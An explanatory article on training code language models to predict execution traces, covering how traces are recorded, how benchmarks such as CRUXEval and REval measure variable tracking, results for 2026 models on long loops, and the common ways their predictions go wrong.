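# Training code language models to predict execution traces: whether they learn to track variables through loops, and whether it improves their code

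## What is an execution trace, and what does predicting one involve?

A code language model is a neural network trained to continue text, much of it source code, and programmers use it to write functions and fix bugs. An execution trace records which line runs at each step of a program and what value each variable holds at that point. Predicting a trace means producing that record from the code and its input, without running the program. Researchers train models to do this partly to predict more accurately what programs do, and partly in the hope that a model that can follow a program will also write better ones.

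### One loop, step by step

The Collatz rule takes a positive integer, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. This Python function repeats the rule until it reaches 1, then returns the number of repetitions:

```
1  def f(n):
2      steps = 0
3      while n != 1:
4          if n % 2 == 0:
5              n = n // 2
6          else:
7              n = 3 * n + 1
8          steps = steps + 1
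9      return steps
```

At any moment of a run, the program state consists of the values of all variables together with the line due to run next. Running that line turns the state into the next one. For the input 6, the run begins like this:

| State | Next line | n | steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | not yet set |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
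| 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

The execution trace is the whole sequence of states. The control flow is the order in which the lines run, which here includes the choice between lines 5 and 7 and the jump from line 8 back to line 3. Four of the nine steps in the table change only the position in the code, so it is often easier to look at the values of (n, steps) after each pass through the loop: (3,1), (10,2), (5,3), (16,4), (8,5), (4,6), (2,7), (1,8). The test on line 3 then fails and the function returns 8. The run executes 35 lines, counting repeats, with four in each of the eight passes, plus line 2, the last test and the return.

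Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models*, define a trace by the same two components, the order of the executed statements and the changes in the variables. The components depend on each other. A model that writes 11 where the true trace has 10 will triple the number on the next pass instead of halving it, and every later value will be wrong. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, still score the components separately, checking whether a model names the right next line and whether it gets the variable values right.

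The state sometimes has to include more than the visible variables. In the function above, n, steps and the line number are enough to work out everything that follows. But in a loop such as `for c in ('a','b','a')`, when c is 'a', you can't tell from the visible variables whether the loop is on its first pass or its last, because Python keeps that position in a hidden iterator. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues therefore add the iteration count to the state whenever the model has only the current state to work from.

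### Why a short loop can have a long trace

The source of `f` is nine lines long, but the length of its trace depends on the input. Starting from 26, the loop makes 10 passes and the program executes 43 lines. Starting from 27, it makes 111 passes and executes 447 lines, and n climbs as high as 9,232. Starting from 28, it makes 18 passes and executes 75 lines. The trace can be arbitrarily long, because starting from 2^k takes exactly k halvings, and therefore 4k + 3 executed lines, for any k.

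The source code of a loop over `range(8)` shows how many passes it makes, but the only general way to find out when the Collatz loop stops is to trace it step by step. Whether it stops for every positive integer is the question Lothar Collatz raised in 1937. This makes the function a good stress test, and Armengol-Estapé and colleagues use it as one. Their largest input, 3038, takes 154 passes, so a model predicting one line at a time has to make 619 correct predictions in a row to get the answer.

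### Five prediction tasks

Papers on "code execution" test models on quite different tasks, and a good score on one does not imply a good score on the others.

| Task | The model receives | The model must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | the code and n = 6 | 8 |
| Input prediction | the code and the result 8 | an n for which `f` returns 8 |
| Next-state prediction | the code and one state, such as (5,3) after the third pass | the state that follows, here (16,4) after one more pass |
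| Full trace prediction | the code and n = 6 | all 35 states, then the result |
| Prediction at a chosen point | the code, n = 6 and a question, such as the value of n after the fifth pass | 8 |

Output prediction is the easiest to grade but shows the least about how the model reached its answer, since a model could guess a number as small as 8. In input prediction, the model is given an output and must find an input that produces it. There may be several right answers (6, 40, 42 and 256 all return 8), so a grader runs the code on whatever input the model proposes.

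With next-state prediction the model starts from a state known to be correct, so the task tests one update and nothing else. In full trace prediction the model builds on its own earlier states, mistakes included. (Researchers can remove this difficulty by feeding in the correct earlier steps, a practice called teacher forcing, which makes scores look better than they would be in real use.)

Asking for the state at one chosen point falls somewhere in between. The model may write out the states leading up to that point, or it may try to predict the chosen state directly. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained some of their models to predict states directly, up to ten steps ahead. Skipping the intermediate states saves a lot of text, but the model then has to account for several updates in one prediction.

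### Training on code and training on traces

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. The training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. On ordinary code, this rewards the model for learning that `n = n // 2` often follows `if n % 2 == 0:`, but doesn't require it to track the value of n as it changes from, say, 6 to 3.

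Ordinary pre-training presents code from top to bottom, like any other text, whereas a run of the Collatz function visits lines 3, 4, 5, 8, 3, 4, 7, 8 and so on. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, criticizes this approach and starts from the premise that a model should learn what code does as well as what it looks like. It describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained partly on traces. Two years earlier, Liu and colleagues had made the similar point that none of the usual pre-training tasks involve execution.

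Training on traces keeps the same mechanism and changes the text. After the code and the input comes the sequence of states, written out as tokens, and the model learns to predict those too. (How to write the states down turns out to matter a good deal for long loops.)

When the real aim is better code, trace prediction is an auxiliary task: a second objective that developers mix in for the sake of the first. The combined loss is a weighted sum,

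L_total = L_code + λ · L_trace

where L_code is the loss on ordinary code, L_trace is the loss on the states, and λ sets how much the traces count. With λ = 0 the training is ordinary again. In practice developers usually set the weight through the data mix. If a share α of the training tokens comes from traces, and the rest from code, the average loss is (1 − α) · L_code + α · L_trace, which has the same effect as λ = α / (1 − α), apart from an overall scale. A mix with one tenth traces corresponds to a λ of about 0.11.

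The second term isn't guaranteed to help the first. Both terms train the same parameters, so what the model learns from traces may carry over to writing code, or it may just use up capacity and training time. A low L_trace shows that the model has learned to predict execution, but whether this improves the code it writes has to be measured separately.

Developers can add traces at several stages of training, and the sizes in *CWM* give an idea of the proportions:

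- Pre-training teaches general next-token prediction on a huge and varied body of text. For CWM this was 8 trillion tokens, about 30% of them code.
- Mid-training continues in the same way on more selective data. CWM had 5 trillion tokens of it. Execution traces and recordings of software agents at work together made up 30% of the mix.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. CWM's SFT used 100 billion tokens.
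- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL) lets the model make its own attempts and rewards those that a program can confirm as correct. CWM did this on programming contests, mathematics and software engineering tasks.

Meta put most of its trace data into mid-training, which is unusually early. Researchers have more often used traces in fine-tuning, where experiments take far less compute.

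### Where the correct traces come from

No human has to label a trace. The interpreter that runs the program already has every value, and a tracer only needs to write the values down. Python comes with a hook for this purpose, `sys.settrace`, which registers a function for the interpreter to call as the program runs. A minimal tracer for the Collatz function looks like this:

```
import sys
trace = []

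def tracer(frame, event, arg):
    if event == "line":
        trace.append((frame.f_lineno, dict(frame.f_locals)))
    return tracer

sys.settrace(tracer)
f(6)
sys.settrace(None)
```

According to Python's reference manual, the tracer takes three arguments: a frame, which gives access to the running function and its local variables; an event, which is "call", "line", "return" or "exception"; and a third argument that depends on the event. On a call, the tracer has to return a function to handle events inside the new scope, which is the reason for the last line of `tracer`. A line event fires when the interpreter is about to execute a line, according to *How It Works*, a page on Python's debugger. So each entry shows the values before its line runs, and the line's effect appears in the next entry. The list for `f(6)` has 35 entries, one for each state.

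Recording traces requires no human work, but it does take computing time. Shannon (2021) notes in *PEP 669*, a proposal for a lighter mechanism, that debuggers and profilers commonly slow Python down by a factor of ten. The proposal became Python's *sys.monitoring*, which can also report individual branches and bytecode instructions, the smaller operations into which Python translates each line.

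The harder problem is finding code that runs, since most code on the internet needs files, packages or inputs that aren't readily available. Liu and colleagues used submissions to programming contests and made small changes to them, such as changing a constant or swapping `break` for `continue`, to get more programs with different traces. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues took about 300,000 Python functions and generated inputs for them, partly by asking a language model to write unit tests and partly by fuzzing, which means trying automatically generated values. They discarded inputs that caused crashes, which left more than 1.5 million executions. Meta used a similar method for *CWM* at a much larger scale, tracing over 120 million functions, and added traces from contest solutions and from the test suites of real repositories.

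These traces record only part of a program's run, so a model trained on them learns about only that part. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues don't trace inside imported libraries or the parts of Python written in C, so a call to a built-in sorting function appears as a single step, however much work it does. Meta's traces leave out global variables and side effects outside the program.

### Early attempts

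The idea is older than large language models. *Learning to Execute* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014) trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to read short Python programs one character at a time and predict what they would print. The network had about 2.5 million parameters. One of the programs sets j to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds 1500 and then 7567, and prints 25011. The programs could contain single loops but not nested ones, because the network reads each program only once and has limited memory. Easy programs also had to be mixed in with hard ones during training, because simply moving from easy to hard sometimes did worse than using no curriculum.

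The network was trained on programs and their final outputs, without any intermediate states, and its results are consistent with that. For a loop that adds 4729 to 1079 ten times, the right answer is 48369, and the four versions of the network gave 48017, 48011, 48101 and 48009. All four got the first two digits right and most of the rest wrong. The scoring was also generous. Accuracy was measured digit by digit with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier digits before each prediction, and the paper says free generation would almost surely score lower. It also leaves open how heavily the network relied on memorisation, since the training and test programs came from the same distribution.

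In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) gave their largest pre-trained language model, with 137 billion parameters, correct solutions to short Python problems and asked it for the output on a test input. Accuracy was 16.4% with only the code in the prompt, 27.2% with two input-output examples and no code, and 28.8% with both. No prompt raised it above 29%. Although only the code fully determines the output, the model evidently got more from the pattern in the examples than from the program.

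Austin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict outputs directly, without a trace. Its accuracy when given only the code rose to 20.8%. When it had to predict the correct output for two test inputs to the same program, accuracy rose only from 8.6% to 9.0%.

They also tested whether this training helped the models write programs. An 8-billion-parameter model gained nothing. The 137-billion-parameter model improved slightly, with about 2.3% more of its samples solving the task and 3.6% more tasks solved at least once. Gains this small are weak evidence, especially since the fine-tuning examples came from the same collection of problems as the test, so familiarity with that kind of program may explain part of the improvement. They suspected that more detailed execution data would work better, and traces provide that detail. The remaining questions are whether a model trained on traces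 can learn to carry variables correctly through a loop and, if it can, whether it writes better code.

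## How accurately do current models predict variable values?

The best published scores of 2026 are above 90% for short functions. Long loops are much harder, especially when the model has to report variables partway through the run. In an October 2026 test, the strongest model gave the right output for 93.0% of short runs but the right values inside a loop only 65.5% of the time. With reasoning turned off, it got 7.8% of those loop states right.

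### Three benchmarks of short programs

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, collected 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and its output. CRUXEval-O is the output-prediction half of this benchmark and CRUXEval-I the input-prediction half. The score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. To get the functions, the researchers prompted Code Llama 34B, a model from Meta, with the names of 69 built-in string, list and dictionary methods, and it generated 102,000 candidates. They kept only those that a good programmer could work out in a minute or so without taking notes. (That ruled out floating-point numbers, imports, and integer operations in which both arguments are larger than 3.)

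GPT-4 still got some of these wrong. One function goes through a list's positions from the second element to the last, counted from the end, and appends a copy of the element at each position. Given [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], it appends 6, 3, 6, 6, because each append changes which elements those positions refer to. GPT-4's answer ended in 6, 1, 3, 1, which are the elements at those positions in the original list.

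The execution task in *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is output prediction, as in CRUXEval-O, and uses code that people wrote. The researchers started with about 2,000 correct solutions to problems on LeetCode, a programming contest site, and filtered out the many that had nested loops, complicated arithmetic or very long runs. This left 479 questions from 85 problems. LiveCodeBench scores in the news are usually for other tasks, though. According to systems-analysis.ru, in July 2026 the project accepted leaderboard submissions only for code generation.

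Neither benchmark covers what happens between input and output. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, filled that gap with REval, a set of 3,152 problems based on existing collections of Python functions and classes. It has four tasks:

- Coverage: does a given line run at all?
- State: what are the value and type of a given variable after a given line? Both have to be right.
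- Path: which line runs next?
- Output: what does the program return?

When a loop runs a line several times and different lines follow it, the path task counts any of them as correct. In the Collatz function with n = 6, line 4 leads sometimes to line 5 and sometimes to line 7, so a model could name either one and be marked correct without knowing which pass through the loop it was on.

REval also scores consistency, on the premise that a model shouldn't be able to predict a program's output if it can't predict which lines run. A problem scores 1 point if all four answers are right, 1/2 if only the output is wrong, 1/4 if only the path and output are wrong, and 1/8 if only coverage is right. Any other pattern scores 0. In 2024 GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.5 out of 100, although its average accuracy was 75.0%. It would have scored roughly 35 if its answers to the four tasks had been independent with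 the same accuracies, so they were only weakly correlated.

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on all three benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model that had extra training in predicting intermediate values. The table compares this model with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Task | GPT-4o | StepCodeReasoner 7B |
|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval-O | 90.5% | 91.6% |
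| CRUXEval-I | 80.6% | 90.5% |
| LiveCodeBench execution | 84.8% | 88.4% |
| REval coverage | 87.5% | 94.4% |
| REval state | 72.4% | 82.3% |
| REval path | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| REval output | 84.5% | 91.8% |

A 14-billion-parameter version did a little better, averaging 93.2% on CRUXEval, 89.1% on LiveCodeBench (outputs and inputs together) and 85.6% on REval. The path task did not show the same progress. Its best score, 68.7%, came from Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an older open model without this training.

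StepCodeReasoner got its scores with help from another language model, which first adds print statements to the code. StepCodeReasoner then predicts what each one prints before it gives its answer. On the original code, without the added print statements, the 7B model's averages drop from 91.1% to 84.8% on CRUXEval and from 86.5% to 77.0% on LiveCodeBench. Wang and colleagues also left out problems with more than ten printed lines and never put a print statement inside a loop. They didn't test the strongest reasoning models of 2026, though, so these figures aren't an upper limit. Wizwand, a site that collects published results, lists a score of 98.8% for input prediction on CRUXEval.

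### Why short functions no longer separate strong models

The leading models have little room left to improve on CRUXEval. Gu and colleagues estimated that the choice of functions alone adds about 1.5 points of noise to a model's score, so if the leading models are all above 90%, a gap of a point or two between them means very little. CRUXEval can still rank small models. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), for example, reports a score of 1.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B on a sample of 200 output questions, with no reasoning allowed before the answer.

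High scores on CRUXEval and the LiveCodeBench execution task are weak evidence that a model can track variables through long loops, partly because both benchmarks exclude programs that are tedious to follow by hand. Excluding them made sense when GPT-4 scored 63% on short functions, but it rules out programs such as a loop of a thousand passes, where a model has to carry variables correctly through many updates.

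Memorisation is another problem, since a fixed set of published inputs and outputs can end up in a model's training data. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 445 pairs of questions. In each pair, the model predicts which lines run on a given input, then changes the input so that a particular skipped branch runs instead. Models that scored well on one of these tasks often failed to get both questions in a pair right.

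These benchmarks give an early hint about how predicting what code does relates to writing it. Across the models that Jain and colleagues tested, scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.89, but that could simply mean that better models are better at everything. Gu and colleagues found cases where one skill improved without the other. For example, WizardCoder 34B, which developers made by further training Code Llama 34B on data from OpenAI's models, solved 73.2% of the problems in a standard code-writing test, against 53.7% for the original, but was no better on CRUXEval. So a model's code writing can improve considerably without its predictions improving, though this result doesn't show whether the reverse is true.

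### Long runs and states inside loops

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), a study led by the company Intent Computing, does include long loops. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most are solutions to the hard contest problems in LiveCodeBench (283 in Python and 35 in C++). Of the rest, 22 solve even harder contest problems, 30 are textbook algorithms, and 30 run a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, on different inputs.

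Each case has four tasks:

- Short run: predict the final output for an input that gives a short trace.
- Long run: do the same for an input that gives a longer trace, with exactly the same code.
- Inside the loop: for the long input, give the values of certain variables at a chosen pass through a loop.
- After the loop: give the same variables just after that loop ends.

The models had no tools and couldn't run code, and each question started a new session. For the two state tasks, the researchers added code that outputs the variables at the checkpoint and then stops the program. They also required at least one variable to differ between the two checkpoints, so a model couldn't get both right by giving the same answer twice.

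One of the cases is abc310_e, a contest problem about NAND, the logical operation that gives 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. With simpler variable names, the core of the program is:

```
ans = zeros = ones = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    ans += ones
print(ans)
```

Take every substring of S and combine its digits from left to right with NAND. The program counts how many of these substrings give 1. At each position, `zeros` and `ones` hold the number of substrings ending there that give 0 and 1. A new 0 turns every earlier result into 1 and adds the one-digit substring "0". A new 1 flips every earlier result and adds the substring "1". For S = 00110, the run goes like this:

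| Pass | ch | zeros | ones | ans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The answer is 9. (As a check, a string of five digits has 15 substrings, and the `zeros` column adds up to the other 6.)

The long input is `01` repeated 501 times, so the loop makes 1,002 passes and the program prints 251502. The checkpoint inside the loop comes after 501 passes, when `ans` is 63250 and `ones` is 500. After the loop, `ans` is 251502 and `ones` is 2. The original code stores `ones` in two variables, so the model has to give three values at each checkpoint.

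A model could work out `ans` without tracing all 1,002 passes. On this input, each 0 sets `ones` to the number of characters before it, and each 1 sets `ones` to 2. The kth pair of characters therefore adds (2k − 2) + 2 = 2k to `ans`, so after k pairs `ans` is k(k + 1). With k = 501, `ans` is 501 × 502 = 251,502. The checkpoint inside the loop comes after 250 pairs and one more 0, when `ans` is 250 × 251 + 500 = 63,250. A correct answer for a long run therefore doesn't prove that the model followed the loop, and a wrong answer could come from an algebra mistake.

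The researchers tested seven settings of four models, with these results:

| Model and reasoning | Short run | Long run | Inside loop | After loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| glm-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| qwen3.8-27b, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| gpt-5.6-sol, off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
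| deepseek-v4-pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| qwen3.8-27b, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With high reasoning, the best and worst models are 11 points apart on short runs and 49 points apart on states inside the loop. On short runs, qwen3.8-27b scores fairly close to gpt-5.6-sol, but it gets a quarter as many loop states right.

These percentages leave out 49 requests that got no response, 47 of them from gpt-5.6-sol with reasoning off. Counting them as wrong lowers that setting's scores by less than one percentage point on each task. The study included no Claude or Gemini models, so 65.5% is the best result among these four models in October 2026, and other models may do better.

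### What reasoning adds

Turning reasoning on makes more difference than anything else in the table. Over all four tasks, it raises gpt-5.6-sol from 25.2% to 74.8%, deepseek-v4-pro from 8.6% to 63.8%, and qwen3.8-27b from 6.3% to 39.4%. A model in reasoning mode can write out intermediate values before it answers. Without reasoning, it has to go more or less straight from the code to the result, which sometimes works for a final output but almost never for several variables halfway through a loop.

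The comparison is imperfect. For gpt-5.6-sol, "off" means the lowest level of reasoning OpenAI offers, and providers differ in how much computation they use for "high". Models also had an hour to respond on high and half an hour on the other settings. Still, gaps of 33 to 55 points within the same model are too large for these differences to explain.

Reasoning used to help less. In 2024 Gu and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps before answering. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting outputs rose from 63% to 82%, but Code Llama 13B's didn't improve. Chen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model on REval, and its accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting rose from 10.8% to 21.4% on the path task but fell from 62.6% to 55.8% on outputs. They suspected that a mistake in the written steps carried through to the answer. Writing out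 the steps seems to help only if the model gets most of them right, and small models in 2024 often didn't.

Hasanov and colleagues found that training for reasoning didn't guarantee a better score on their paired questions, and some general-purpose models beat reasoning models. This doesn't contradict the October result, because they compared models that differ in many ways besides reasoning and used short programs, which have fewer values to write down.

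### Is it the length of the run?

The short and long runs use identical code, so they can be compared case by case. Python has 2,397 such comparisons across the seven settings. Moving to the longer input turned 528 right answers wrong and 147 wrong answers right. Most of this imbalance comes from the settings with high reasoning, where the counts were 339 and 26. With reasoning off, they were 189 and 121.

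Accuracy was 15.9 points lower on the longer inputs overall, and 22.8 points lower for the high-reasoning settings alone. The comparisons aren't independent, since every setting was tested on the same programs and the 30 NetworkX cases all run the same code. To allow for this, the researchers resampled whole programs, along with all the answers about them, 10,000 times. The 95% interval for the overall gap was 12.1 to 20.1 points, so the gap isn't due to a few unusual programs.

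The paper doesn't conclude from this that models lose track of variables over long runs. A longer input changes several things besides the number of steps. In abc310_e, the model has to read 1,002 characters instead of 5, add much larger numbers, and write six digits instead of one. In other programs, the longer input may also make the code take different branches. The state tasks change even more, because the code has an added checkpoint and the model has to give several values in JSON, a structured data format. A single wrong value makes the whole answer wrong.

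The table contains some evidence that accuracy depends on more than the number of steps. All seven settings did worse on the checkpoint inside the loop than on the final output of the same run, even though the checkpoint takes fewer steps to reach. One possible reason is that the final output answers a contest problem, which a model may recognise and solve by a different method, while the value of a variable at pass 502 depends on how this particular program works.

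The amount of data a program holds might also explain the errors. It was measured as the peak size, max |S_t|, and as the cumulative load, L = Σ|S_t|, where |S_t| is the size of the state at step t. The cumulative load grows with both the size of the state and the number of steps. When all the tasks were pooled, a higher load went with more errors in 14 of the 15 groups of Python results that could be analysed. But the long runs and state tasks have high loads and are also harder for other reasons, so pooling mixes these effects.

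They therefore fitted a regression to 8,721 Python answers, adjusting for the source of the program, the task and the model setting. Doubling the trace length raised the odds of an error by an estimated 5% (95% interval: −1% to +11%), and doubling the peak state size raised them by 2% (−4% to +9%). When they added cumulative load to the regression, they found no evidence that it makes errors more likely. Doubling it changed the odds of an error by an estimated −14% (−27% to +1%).

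This result is compatible with the 15.9-point gap because the regression adjusts for the task, which removes the average difference between short and long runs. It tests only whether longer traces go with more errors within the same task, where the programs also differ in many other ways. The three measurements are also strongly correlated (between 0.75 and 0.93), so it's hard to separate their effects. I read this as weak evidence about length rather than evidence that length doesn't matter. A better test would vary only the number of passes and keep the branches and the form of the answer the same, which the paper suggests as future work.

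They also ran a small pilot to test whether knowing a shortcut helps. For each of 12 difficult programs, they gave gpt-5.6-sol a correct rule about the computation, such as a recurrence, without giving away the answer. It got 26 of 36 answers right with the rules and 24 without them. When it also had to explain its reasoning, it got 24 right either way. In some explanations, it stated the rule correctly but then applied it incorrectly.

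### Library code and whole repositories

The models did far worse on the 30 NetworkX cases than on the rest. These cases use the network simplex algorithm, which finds the lowest-cost way to send a flow through a network, on graphs that the researchers chose from 90,000 candidates. The strongest setting got 6 of 120 answers right, none of them on the state tasks, and the other six settings got none right. Ignoring extra spaces around the answers would have added only five correct ones across all the settings, so strict grading isn't the main explanation. Excluding the NetworkX cases would raise the headline figures slightly, with gpt-5.6-sol at high reasoning scoring about 71% inside the loop and 69% after it.

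One routine can't represent library code in general, and when nearly every answer is wrong, the results reveal little about what makes the task hard. But models also score poorly on other realistic software. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 questions about what happens when tests run in 12 large Python repositories, such as how many times a loop body runs before a particular `break`. In September 2026 the best of five models, GPT-5.4, answered 37.7% correctly. It did relatively well on simple loops and on branches within one function, and badly when it had to follow calls across functions. It got only 6% right on questions about which earlier assignment supplied a value.

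Taherkhani and colleagues then selected 58 questions that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly and changed the inputs. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 43.1%. Some of this drop was inevitable, because they had picked questions it got right and looked for changes that made them harder. Two other models give a fairer measure, because they weren't used to choose the changes. Their accuracy fell from about 47% to 24%, so a model that can predict what a program does on one input may well fail on another.

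## How do predictions go wrong in loops?

A loop gives a model many chances to make a mistake, and a single mistake can make every later step wrong. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, sorted about 1,400 wrong predictions by cause and found that nearly half came from wrong calculations. By contrast, Meta's CWM, which was trained on execution traces, fails on long sequences of commands mostly by writing down the wrong next command.

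### Small error rates over long runs

If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets a run of T steps right with probability p^T. At 99% per step, it gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). An even chance over 14,000 steps takes a p of about 0.99995, or one mistake in 20,000 steps. For three runs of the Collatz function, the formula gives:

| Accuracy per step | n = 6 (35 steps) | n = 27 (447 steps) | n = 3038 (619 steps) |
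|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 64% | 54% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 96% | 94% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a model with per-step accuracy p can complete a run of ln(s) / ln(p) steps with success rate s. With s = 0.5, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show in a test of single steps, therefore makes the feasible run ten times longer.

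The formula assumes that p stays constant, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. Real programs sometimes break the last assumption. If a loop only keeps the largest value so far, a mistake in one of the smaller values may not affect the result. Similarly, `x = 0` at the top of the loop body erases any earlier mistake in `x`.

Sinha and colleagues tested the other two. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with a number, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

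Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the history. Models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the history contained more wrong answers, so the errors aren't independent. Larger models still showed this effect, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't.

That exception may not carry over to execution traces. The reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, whereas a model writing a trace has to build each state on the one before. Reasoning models can also do many additions in one go (GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy), but a sum can be split up and added in any order, which isn't possible with the Collatz loop. *LEAD* (2026), which looks at long puzzles, notes that larger models get more single steps right but still suffer from compounding error.

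Accuracy on actual code falls less regularly than p^T. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) counted the decisions in each run of a CRUXEval function, meaning every loop check and every condition in an `if`. Across 14 models, output accuracy averaged 58.5% with at most one decision and 33.7% with more than 27. It was almost flat, at about 48%, from 6 to 15 decisions. The programs in these groups differ, and many of the models were small, so these averages don't give an error rate per decision. Gemini 3 Pro even did slightly better on runs with more decisions.

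### Which errors are most common?

Abdollahi and colleagues tested four reasoning models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini. The 427 programs came from LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems with extra tests. Each program had five ordinary inputs, five edge cases such as very long strings or very large numbers, and two invalid inputs. The models predicted correctly at least 85% of the time on every type of input. Three researchers then read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and labelled the cause, and three others reviewed the labels.

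These are the totals for valid inputs, adding up all four models:

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation, conversion or count | 670 | 48% |
| Wrong index or slice | 127 | 9% |
| Right reasoning, wrong final answer | 116 | 8% |
| Skipped statement | 113 | 8% |
| Unchecked or illogical step | 99 | 7% |
| Misread input | 97 | 7% |
| Wrong branch or loop condition | 89 | 6% |
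| Misunderstood built-in function | 55 | 4% |
| Invented value or error | 34 | 2% |

Abdollahi and colleagues rank control-flow errors second in their summary, but these errors come seventh in their own counts. Calculation errors make up a large share partly because of the choice of inputs, since about 70% of them occurred on edge cases. Inputs such as a string of 100 letters or an integer near 2^64 can easily cause counting or arithmetic errors.

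Models usually seem to identify the code's purpose correctly. In 47 of 50 failures by a small model in *CodeReasoner* (2025), the model described the program correctly, then made a mistake while simulating the run. Weaker models from early 2025 made more basic mistakes. A manual check of 90 traces from nine models in *CoCoNUT* (2025) found only 23% correct. Models skipped statements in 16% of the traces and conditions in 8%. In another 20%, they mishandled lines such as `else`, which mark a block but don't run as separate steps.

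### Miscounting the passes

Some loops run a different number of times than they appear to:

```
count = 0
for i in range(-11, 0, -1):
    count += 1
```

The loop body never runs. The range starts at −11 and goes down, away from 0, so it's empty and `count` stays at 0. Claude 4 Sonnet read a range like this as going from −11 up to −1, which would give 11 passes.

Models usually find the number of passes easier to predict than the values of variables. *CodeSense* (Roy, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 105 loops from real Python projects. The models predicted the number of passes best, values inside the loop less well, and values after the loop worst. A line such as `for i in range(100)` shows the number of passes but not what the loop computes.

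A model can also get the number of iterations right but the loop variable wrong. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) includes a loop over `zip(range(2, n + 2), S, A)`. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly predicted that the loop would run once, but started `j` at 1 instead of 2. As a result, it put the wrong elements into a list, and then predicted an exception that never happens.

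A prediction that is off by a single pass through the loop can be far from the correct value. In the NAND program from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, `ones` drops from 500 to 2 in the pass right after the checkpoint.

Then there are loops that never end. Spiess and colleagues had 36 inputs that sent a `while` loop into an infinite run. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 64% of them, GPT-5 Nano 28% and GPT-5.2 none. The prompt asked for an output value and didn't mention errors, though, so some models may have noticed the problem and still tried to supply a value. (When the researchers added errors to the prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy on failing runs of all kinds rose from 15% to 81%.)

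### Skipped updates and wrong branches

A stale value is one that the program has already replaced but the model is still using. This loop adds up the differences between neighbouring numbers:

```
total, prev = 0, 0
for x in [4, 7, 9]:
    total += x - prev
    prev = x
```

The correct values of `total` are 4, 7 and 9. If a model skips `prev = x` on the second pass, `prev` is still 4 on the third, so the model adds 5 instead of 2 and ends with 12. `total` is still correct after the second pass, so the error doesn't appear there until the third.

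A wrong branch can be just as hard to spot. This code counts the runs of equal letters in a string:

```
runs = 1
for i in range(1, len(s)):
    if s[i] != s[i-1]:
        runs += 1
```

For `"aabba"` the answer is 3. In a similar program, Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded `s[9] == s[8]` as true although the letters were different. One such mistake here changes the answer by 1, but the rest of the trace can still be correct. In the Collatz function, one wrong branch changes n, which affects every later branch.

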